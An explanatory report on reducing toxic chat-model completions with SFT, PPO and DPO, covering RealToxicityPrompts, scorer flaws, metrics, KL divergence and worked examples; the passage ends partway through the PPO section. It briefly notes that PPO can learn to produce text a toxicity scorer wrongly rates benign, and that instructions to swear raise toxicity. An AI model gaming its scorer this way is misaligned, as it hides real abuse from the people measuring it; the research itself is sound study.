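# Supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO as ways to reduce toxic completions in chat language models

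## What counts as a toxic completion and how it is measured

Chat models, the language models behind conversational assistants, sometimes write insults, slurs or threats. Three common methods of further training can reduce this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers that contain no abuse. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes answers, a second program scores each one for toxicity, and training adjusts the model in limited steps towards the less toxic answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one benign and one toxic, and trains the model to favour the benign one. Researchers have mostly compared these methods on open models with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with the commercial systems of 2026.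 Every such comparison depends on how researchers define and measure toxicity, and studies differ on both.

### Completions and their probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The text that results is the completion of the prompt. For a prompt x and a completion y of T tokens, the probability of the whole completion is a product:

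π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The symbol π stands for the policy, the usual name for a model under training when it is treated as a probability distribution over completions. A model's toxicity is then a matter of degree, because it gives toxic completions some share of its probability. A single sample can easily miss them.

A base model is trained only to predict text, most of it from the web. Given the first half of an angry forum post, it will tend to continue angrily, because such posts usually do. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users in conversation, and developers normally use that stage to discourage abusive replies as well.

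### Abusive wording and dangerous help

In this report, a toxic completion is one that a classifier or human rater judges insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive, and a benign completion is one judged not toxic. The definition concerns wording and excludes compliance with dangerous requests, which is a separate failure. A polite guide to writing malware is therefore benign under this definition, even though refusing the same request with a string of slurs would be toxic.

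Much of the safety literature measures only compliance. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers had tested in eight model families and found safety evaluations for five and toxicity evaluations for none. Some developers do report toxicity: *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) notes that the technical papers for Gemma, Phi-3 and Llama 2 all gave toxicity rates. But compliance is the dominant measure for the newest commercial models. The main figure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is the share of responses that company policy does not disallow. An improvement in that figure does not necessarily mean that the responses are more civil.

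### RealToxicityPrompts

Most toxicity studies take their prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each sentence for toxicity, and sampled 25,000 from each of four equal score bands. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Scored on their own, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

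Five base models of the time, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, wrote 25 completions for each prompt. On 1,225 prompts, all five produced at least one completion with a toxicity score of about 0.9 out of 1. These prompts form the "challenging" subset, which the released dataset marks with a true-or-false field. Later users report slightly different sizes; *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) used 1,199. Many of the prompts are already abusive. Others look innocent but break off at an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a phrase such as "full of". Because the prompts were selected for drawing highly toxic text from base models of 2020, results on the subset describe how models behave under provocation and don't indicate what an ordinary user sees.

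### The scorers and their errors

Millions of completions are too many for people to read, so a classifier scores each one for toxicity between 0 and 1. The usual cut-off for "toxic" is 0.5.

Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that others would probably leave the conversation. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and users will get no help moving to an alternative. After that date, nobody will be able to reproduce Perspective scores, including many of the published figures on SFT, PPO and DPO.

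Gehman and two co-authors judged 100 human-written documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88%. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The GPT-2 figures are the relevant ones here, and they are not very reassuring. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and collected its known faults. Perspective misses hate that depends on background knowledge, and it flags replies that argue against hate. In early tests it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and its errors fall unevenly across dialects. It also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for the 20-token completions of the early studies, but a 150-word chat answer runs well past it.

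Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration used a sample in which half the texts were toxic. Arithmetic supports their objection. In such a sample, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 4 texts in 100 are toxic, the same score means odds of 9 × (4/96), or 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. Scores can still rank texts, but the 0.5 cutoff is a convention and doesn't correspond to a 50% probability of toxicity in ordinary traffic.

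The alternatives also have limitations. Hawkins and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model. This classifier is the default toxicity measure in a popular software library from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. It defines hate speech as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion, so it doesn't cover a personal insult that mentions no group. Detoxify is an open classifier that anyone can download and keep, so researchers can still use it if a hosted service shuts down. However, its makers trained it on data that Jigsaw released, and they warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

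When the same scorer selects the training data and grades the result, the evaluation can't reveal the scorer's mistakes. PPO makes this problem worse because the model can learn to produce completions that the scorer wrongly rates as non-toxic.

### The metrics

Researchers summarise the scores in several ways. The toxicity rate is the share of all completions that score above the cut-off. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's k completions (usually k = 25), averaged over prompts. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a measure of the worst case, and also defines toxicity probability as the share of prompts for which at least one of the k completions is toxic.

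Suppose a model writes four completions for each of two prompts, with these invented scores:

| | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 | Completion 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One completion in eight scores above 0.5, so the toxicity rate is 12.5%. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts produced a toxic completion.

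These metrics can change even when the model stays the same. If only two of the four completions per prompt are chosen at random and scored, expected maximum toxicity drops to 0.37 on average. If all four are kept but a different scorer gives 0.55 to the text that had 0.40, with all other scores unchanged, the toxicity rate doubles to 25% and toxicity probability rises to 100%. Harsher prompts would also raise all three numbers.

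Perplexity serves as a check that the text is still fluent. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(y_t | earlier tokens) )

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, though dull and repetitive text also scores low. Papers measure it in different ways. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) used a second, larger model to score the completions. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text and reported its logarithm, so their 3.08 for GPT-2 Medium corresponds to a perplexity of about 22.

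### Why figures from different studies do not compare

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The texts were the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the classifier, and the researchers could find no announcement that explained the shift. When they rescored the stored completions of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on toxicity rate. Rescoring also lowered one detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method scored this year may therefore look better than a rival with an older published score only because the two were scored at different times.

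Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, vary even more. Besides the two studies already mentioned, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested it on toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that Kini and colleagues also drew on. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a test with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups.

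| Study | Provocative prompts | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kini and colleagues | About 1,200 from RealToxicityPrompts | Completions at 0.5 or above on Perspective | 3.2% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 1,000 from RealToxicityPrompts with high "severe toxicity" | Completions above 0.5 on the RoBERTa classifier | 7.2% |
| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | ToxiGen | "Toxic ratio" | 39.5% |
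| Zhang and colleagues | DecodingTrust toxic set | "Toxicity probability" on Perspective | 62.8% |

The first and last rows share a scorer and a source of prompts, but they differ by a factor of twenty. The metric may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues describe their toxicity probability as an average score, but the standard definition is the probability that at least one of 25 completions is toxic. If each completion has a 3.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − 0.968²⁵, or about 56%, which is not far from their figure. Differences in how each team presented the prompts to the model could also account for some of the gap. Only comparisons within one study, with the same prompts, sample count and scorer, are much help in judging which training method works better.

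### How often chat models are toxic now

With that caution, recent evidence suggests that toxic completions are rare on ordinary prompts and that the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. Hawkins and colleagues tested six chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts and found toxicity rates between 0.2% and 2.8%. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which two models, LLaMA and OLMo, each completed 1,000 prompts 100 times. The vast majority of prompts were unlikely to produce anything toxic, but one prompt led to toxic text in 27 of LLaMA's 100 completions and 3 of OLMo's.

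Provocation raises the toxicity rate by an amount that depends heavily on the model. In the audit by Kini and colleagues, five chat models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters had toxicity rates from 3% to 28% on the toxic prompts when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was neutral. Instructions to swear and be offensive raised the rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 21% to 67%, but only from 3.2% to 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training for step-by-step reasoning can undo earlier reductions in toxicity. Under neutral instructions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model had a rate of 7% and its reasoning counterpart had a rate of 33%.

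These are all fairly small open models, and comparable figures for the largest commercial systems are scarce. OpenAI builds its main tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### A toy model and KL divergence

Sampled scores show what a model wrote. Training acts on the probabilities underneath, and those are easier to follow in a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose a user complains that an answer was wrong, and the model has only three possible completions:

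- A, a friendly apology with a correction, has probability 0.5.
- B, a curt but benign correction, has probability 0.3.
- C, an insult, has probability 0.2.

The toxicity rate on this prompt is 20%, and the chance of at least one insult in 25 draws is 99.6%. Training should move probability away from C, but there is more than one place to put it. To keep track of the movement, researchers hold on to a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and compute the KL divergence between the two:

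KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The sum runs over all completions y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy departs from the reference. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
| Policy 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.540 |

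For Policy 1 the sum is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.094. A real model has too many possible completions to list, so in practice one estimates the sum by drawing completions from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio.

KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. In the reasoning models that Kini and colleagues audited, larger divergence from the original chat model often accompanied worse behaviour. In the toy model, both policies cut the toxicity rate from 20% to 5%, but Policy 2's divergence was almost six times as large because it also dropped B, a completion that was rude but otherwise fine.

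## The case for supervised fine-tuning on benign completions

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of an insult indirectly. It raises the probability of benign example completions, and because the probabilities of all completions sum to one, the total probability of the others must fall.

The case for SFT on benign completions is mostly practical. A team needs only good examples, without toxic text, a reward signal or fresh samples from the model. Training uses the same loss as pretraining and is about as stable, because the dataset is fixed and every position in it has one correct next token. SFT may also need little data. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, criticise plain SFT, but they cite earlier work in which a small, carefully curated dataset was enough to produce a helpful assistant. Their own method keeps the SFT loss and adds a lightly weighted penalty. PPO and DPO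 normally start from a model that has already gone through SFT, so advocates of SFT can reasonably ask why a developer should add another stage if SFT alone is enough.

### Where the benign completions come from

People can write the benign completions, which gives the most control over tone. Solaiman and Dennison, for example, wrote a dataset by hand to reflect a chosen set of values, as Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) mention in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*.

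A toxicity scorer can also select benign text from a larger supply. Gehman and colleagues used one to filter web pages. Wang and colleagues had the model write 100,000 documents, scored them with Perspective and kept the less toxic half. The corresponding procedure for a chat model is rejection sampling. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a training library, describes it as sampling several answers to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it. For detoxification, the reward would be higher for less toxic answers.

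Rewriting starts from toxic text and tries to keep its meaning, so the resulting examples cover the subjects on which people tend to be abusive. A filter would remove many of these subjects. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) automate rewriting by prompting a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite hateful sentences. At each token, they also lower the scores of words that are much more probable under a small model trained on hate speech than under the rewriting model. They sample rewrites at several levels of randomness and keep the one that best combines low toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, with similarity to the original.

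### The loss and the mask

Each training example consists of a prompt x and a benign completion y of T tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

L_SFT = −(1/T) × Σ ln π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, gives the same expression with the sign reversed, as a quantity to maximise. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to the three tokens of a completion, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.77. The exponential of the loss, here 2.15, is the model's perplexity on that completion, so SFT minimises perplexity on benign text.

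A recorded conversation also contains the user's messages, and the loss should leave them out. Software does this with a mask m_t, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others:

L_SFT = −Σ m_t × ln π(token_t | earlier tokens) / Σ m_t

The user's message is masked out of the loss, so the model uses it as context but isn't trained to produce it. Forgetting the mask is a common mistake, and it is especially harmful in detoxification because the prompts are often abusive. An unmasked loss would train the model to write the abuse as well as the polite answer. For the same reason, the mask should also cover any toxic assistant replies earlier in the transcript. Studies that train base models on whole documents use no mask, because every token is part of the example.

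### One step in the toy model

Suppose the training example is A, the friendly apology from the toy model, where B is the curt correction and C the insult. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of ln π(A) is 1 − π(A) for A's own logit, and minus the option's own probability for each of the others. One gradient step of size 1 gives:

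| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in logit | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Before × exp(change) | 0.824 | 0.222 | 0.164 |
| Probability after | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The step lowers the toxicity rate from 20% to 14%, but B, which was harmless, loses nearly twice as much probability as C, the insult. SFT lowers the probability of each alternative according to how probable it already is, regardless of its toxicity. After six such steps, C is below 5%, but B has also dropped from 30% to about 5%, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.37. Policy 1 in the earlier comparison reached the same toxicity rate with a divergence of 0.094.

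A developer can reduce this waste by sampling the model's own replies and deleting the insults. Five-eighths of the remaining examples are then A and three-eighths are B, so the average changes in the logits are +0.125 for A, +0.075 for B and −0.20 for C. One step lowers the probability of C, the insult, to about 0.16. This reduction is slightly smaller than before, but neither benign reply becomes less likely.

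### Evidence that supervised training can detoxify

The early evidence comes from base models. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. On toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 fell from 88% to 59%, and on non-toxic prompts it fell from 48% to 23%. This was a large effect for such a simple procedure, though more than half of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic completion.

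Wang and colleagues then tested the approach on models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, a far wider range than in most detoxification work. They compared the cleanest 2% of their web text with text that each model had written itself. The table shows toxicity probability over all of RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model size | Before | After training on filtered web text | After training on the model's own filtered text |
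|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Fine-tuning on the models' own text reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on web text at every model size, even though the web dataset was three times as large. Wang and colleagues think this is because the text is close to what the model would write anyway, which fits the toy calculation. General performance suffered only modestly. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.2 to 11.2, and average accuracy on nine language tasks hardly changed. Larger models were harder to detoxify. Five passes over the data instead of three lowered the largest model's toxicity probability to 39%, but its accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.8%. Training only small added layers, known as adapters, worked better, with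 a toxicity probability of 41% and an accuracy of 63.3%.

In this study, 187 crowd workers rated samples from 19 of the models, and their average ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.97. This eases the concern that the study used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the models. The results were weaker on toxic prompts, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity fell only from 90% to 77%.

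Wang and colleagues also noted that their 27% relative reduction at 530 billion parameters was close to the 25% OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT, an early chat model whose training required human demonstrations and rankings. The two figures come from different models and set-ups, so the comparison shows at most that supervised training was competitive at the time.

The more recent *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used far less data and included chat models. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model on 300 neutral sentences in one language. They took the sentences from a dataset that pairs toxic texts with neutral rewrites, and trained only on the rewrites. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters, and repeated the experiment with seven training languages and four models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. They then asked each model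 to complete toxic and neutral sentences in several languages and averaged the Perspective scores. Two A100 graphics processors were enough for all 392 configurations in the study, which supports the claim that SFT needs little compute.

The results are much less even than the paper's summary suggests. For mT5-large, an older base model, the average score on toxic sentences that had no counterpart in the training data fell from 26 to between 9 and 10. The training language made almost no difference. On the toxic sentences whose rewrites had been in the training data, the fall was about 14 points from 24.5. For the chat model aya-expanse-8B, the training language decided whether toxicity fell or rose:

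| Training language | Score on unseen toxic sentences | Score on neutral sentences | Perplexity on neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 10.5 | 35 |
| Spanish | 12.7 | 11.7 | 123 |
| German | 13.6 | 14.7 | 24 |
| Arabic | 19.7 | 15.1 | 30 |
| Russian | 21.7 | 11.9 | 35 |
| English | 26.2 | 21.0 | 41 |
| Hindi | 31.2 | 22.7 | 35 |
| Chinese | 33.4 | 23.7 | 33 |

Training on German or Spanish cut toxicity on toxic sentences by more than 40%, but the Spanish version more than tripled perplexity. Training on English, Hindi or Chinese made the model worse. On neutral sentences, every training language raised toxicity, and English doubled it. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to similarity of script and each language's share of the pretraining data, but that does not obviously account for the poor result with English. Fine-tuning on bare sentences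 may instead have removed some of the politeness that aya-expanse had acquired in its chat training. A few hundred benign sentences can be enough to detoxify a model, but they do not reliably do so.

### The missing penalty

Critics object that SFT contains no information about what to avoid. Hong and colleagues argue that cross-entropy rewards good completions but has no mechanism for penalising unwanted ones. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the preferred replies in a dataset of human preferences. During training, the rejected replies became more probable along with the preferred ones, and some ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts.

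This could not happen in the toy model, where making A more likely always makes B and C less likely. But a real model computes the probabilities of all its completions with the same parameters. A polite reply and a rude one to the same question share a topic, a format and many words, so training on the first can make the second more likely too. The experiment is only indirect evidence about toxicity, because many rejected replies in that dataset are merely less helpful. Also, a base model that has just begun to learn the form of a conversation will give more probability to replies of every kind. Controlled comparisons of SFT and DPO are needed to show how much the missing penalty matters for abuse.

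One reply is that the examples were not clean enough. Wang and colleagues also trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that human annotators had labelled non-toxic, and its toxicity probability rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. They suspect the comments caused the increase, because they had a much higher average toxicity score than the model's own filtered text. This supports stricter filtering, since supposedly good data can still contain toxic text. But a strict filter discards a lot of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that removing all undesirable text makes a model less capable and less robust.

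Weighting offers a way to keep the data. In reward-weighted regression, one of the methods that Korbak and colleagues tested, each segment of text has a weight in training that grows exponentially with its reward:

objective = Σ ln π(segment | earlier text) × exp(R / β)

Here R is the negative of the toxicity score, and β sets how sharply the weights differ. With β = 0.1, a sentence that scores 0.05 has a weight of 0.61, and one that scores 0.90 has a weight of about 0.0001. With β = 1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.41, so the toxic sentence still has a considerable effect on training. Because the weight is never negative, weighting can make the model almost ignore a toxic example, but it can't train the model to avoid producing it.

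Conditioning uses the toxic examples as well as the benign ones. The developer puts a marker before each piece of training text to label it as good or bad, so the model learns what both kinds look like and which marker goes with each. When the model is used, the developer always supplies the "good" marker. When Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 88% to 84%. Korbak and colleagues had far more success with a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch with a marker on every sentence. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, against 0.0141 for ordinary training. They report that labelling individual sentences instead of whole documents made a substantial difference. Adding the markers only after ordinary pretraining was much less effective, which limits how far the result applies to a finished chat model.

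Later variants replace the two markers with scores. *OpenRLHF* describes SteerLM, which fine-tunes on answers labelled along several dimensions and lets the user choose the values. Goal-conditioned supervised learning also trains the model towards a stated target.

Korbak and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which adds an explicit penalty. It treats good segments as SFT does, but for bad segments it maximises ln(1 − π(token)), which directly lowers the probability of each toxic token. Conditioning was better overall, but according to the chapter on this work in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), unlikelihood training held up better on toxicity when testers deliberately tried to provoke the model. This exception favours the critics and is important for a chat model that has to deal with hostile users.

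It is also possible to build the information about toxicity into the choice of benign text. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to obtain a toxic model. They then generated text that the original model considers much more probable than the toxic one does, using the score

s(x) = ln π_base(x) − ln π_toxic(x)

To a first approximation, this score measures how far a training step on x would move the parameters in the opposite direction to the change that made the model toxic. Ordinary SFT on high-scoring text therefore acts roughly like subtracting the parameter change from hate-speech training. The text from GPT-2 also reduced toxicity in other base models. For LLaMA2-7B, the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25 fell from 58% to 29%. Plain GPT-2 samples, which were almost as clean by Detoxify's scores,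 only reduced it to 57%, so the selection clearly mattered. However, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 42% to 36%.

Shao and colleagues reduced toxicity further with their rewritten sentences. LLaMA2-7B's toxicity fell from 59% to 16%, compared with 28% using the *UniDetox* text. But the perplexity of its completions rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of two-word sequences in them fell by half. Shao and colleagues also used Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to grade them later, so part of the gain may be specific to that classifier. Both methods keep the simple loss of SFT but lose the advantage of not needing toxic text, because they depend on a corpus of hate speech and a model trained on it.

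## The case for PPO against a toxicity score

SFT has no way to mark a completion as bad. In PPO, a toxicity scorer rates what the model writes, and a bad rating makes that completion less likely. PPO therefore trains directly against the toxicity score, and it targets the insults the model itself writes rather than those in a dataset. A team needs prompts and a scorer, but not example answers or preference pairs.

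This use of PPO comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score usually comes from a reward model, a classifier trained on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that SFT trains a model to predict the next token, whereas RLHF tunes whole responses and shows the model which ones to avoid. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Here the proxy is a toxicity classifier, and most objections to PPO concern the classifier's mistakes.

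### One training round

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give realistic settings for a detoxification run in *Dr. Post-Training*. They trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open base model, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In each of 110 rounds, the model continued each of 256 prompts with up to 30 tokens.

The scorer then gives each finished completion y a reward R(x, y), which is higher for less toxic text. Maximising this number alone can ruin the model's writing, so the software also charges for departing from the reference model. As *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes for the same set-up, the scorer's reward arrives once, at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token:

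r_t = −β × ln( π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens) ), plus R(x, y) if t is the last token

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. If β is 0.1 and a token's probability has risen from 0.10 under the reference model to 0.30 under the policy, the penalty for that token is 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11. A token that has become less likely gets a small bonus. Averaged over many completions, these penalties and bonuses add up to β times the KL divergence.

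A low reward at the end does not reveal which of the 30 tokens caused it. PPO therefore trains a value model, often just an extra output layer on the policy, to predict the total reward still to come from a partial completion. Call its prediction V_t before token t and V_{t+1} after it. The surprise at each token, and the advantage computed from the surprises, are:

δ_t = r_t + γ × V_{t+1} − V_t

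Â_t = δ_t + γλ × δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² × δ_{t+2} + …

Hu and colleagues set the discount γ to 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The parameter λ, which they set to 0.95, controls how far back credit or blame extends. Suppose the value model predicts 0.7 after "Sorry, you are such an" and −0.8 after the next word, "idiot". Ignoring the small KL penalty, the prediction error at "idiot" is −1.5. The word "an" receives 95% of that error, and "such" receives about 90%.

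Finally, the software adjusts the policy to increase the clipped objective, averaged over all tokens:

L = min( ρ_t × Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â_t ), where ρ_t = π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_old(y_t | earlier tokens)

Here π_old is the policy that generated this round's completions. It changes every round, while π_ref stays fixed throughout training. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, if a token had probability 0.10 when it was generated, there is no further gain from raising its probability above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two terms, an insulting token that has become more likely since the round began still receives its full penalty.

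Clipping matters because PPO uses each batch several times, four in this run, and the policy drifts away from π_old, the policy that generated the completions. Clipping removes the incentive to drift further but doesn't enforce a hard limit. Hu and colleagues also skipped the rest of a round's updates if the KL divergence from π_old exceeded 0.45. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards π_old.

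### One step in the toy model

Underneath the clipping lies a simpler rule, the policy gradient. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, give it as

gradient = average over sampled completions of (R(x, y) − b) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

The baseline b is typically the average reward, and subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The rest of the expression is the SFT gradient, weighted by how much better or worse than average the completion was. A worse-than-average completion gets a negative weight, which is not possible in SFT.

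In the toy model, let the scorer give +1 to the friendly apology A and the curt correction B, and −1 to the insult C. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each logit then changes by the option's probability times its advantage:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Advantage (reward − 0.6) | +0.4 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Change in logit | +0.20 | +0.12 | −0.32 |
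| Before × exp(change) | 0.611 | 0.338 | 0.145 |
| Probability after | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Both benign completions become more likely, whereas SFT on A alone cut B's probability from 0.30 to 0.18. PPO would take several smaller steps and stop applying C's own penalty for the rest of that round once C's probability fell below 0.16.

PPO compares less favorably with SFT on the model's own filtered replies. That SFT changed the logits by +0.125, +0.075 and −0.20, and the PPO changes are exactly 1.6 times as large. If the scorer only passes or fails each completion, the two methods start in the same direction. Unlike this form of SFT, PPO can use graded scores and draws new completions from the updated model in every round.

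### Where the KL penalty leads

Over many rounds, training aims to maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective in this form:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best possible policy has an exact formula. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all completions, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β ln(π* / π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

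J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. In the toy model, the optimum is:

| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.373 | 0.005 | 0.200 |

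The insult falls to 3.3% or 0.5%, and the two benign completions keep their original ratio of 5 to 3. SFT on A needed a divergence of 0.37 to bring C down to 5%, whereas removing C completely would need only 0.22 if A and B kept their ratio. The strongest theoretical argument for PPO is that, given a correct scorer, it changes the model no more than the reduction in toxicity requires.

Real training does not reach the optimum, because the policy can learn directly only from completions it samples. Once C's probability has fallen to 1%, a policy-gradient step changes its logit by about −0.02, a sixteenth of the first step's change. If one completion in 1,000 is abusive, a batch of 256 has a 23% chance of containing any abuse.

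Zhao and colleagues tested PPO in an experiment small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a base model, on the single prompt "This man is a", allowed it two tokens, and used a toxicity classifier as the reward. PPO quickly reduced the total probability of a list of mostly swear words, then made little further progress. Their own method trains a second model to find low-reward text and pushes the policy away from that text. With this method, the probability of swearing kept falling to a much lower level. The average reward was almost the same for every method, so a developer who watched only that number would miss the difference. Chat models already rarely produce toxic completions on ordinary prompts, so PPO on such prompts would start close to the point where learning slows down.

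### Toxicity experiments

All the PPO toxicity runs described here used base models with 6 billion parameters or fewer. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They built their own scorer from comments published by Jigsaw. It learned to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation as well as toxicity, because ordinary toxicity classifiers tend to mistake such mentions for abuse. They used no value model, and instead took as the baseline the reward for the completion the current policy writes when it always chooses the most probable token.

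They evaluated the model on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 20 completions for each. Perspective supplied the scores:

| | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 70% | 23% |
| SFT on non-toxic web text | 0.49 | 45% | 14% |
| PPO | 0.17 | 4% | 0.5% |

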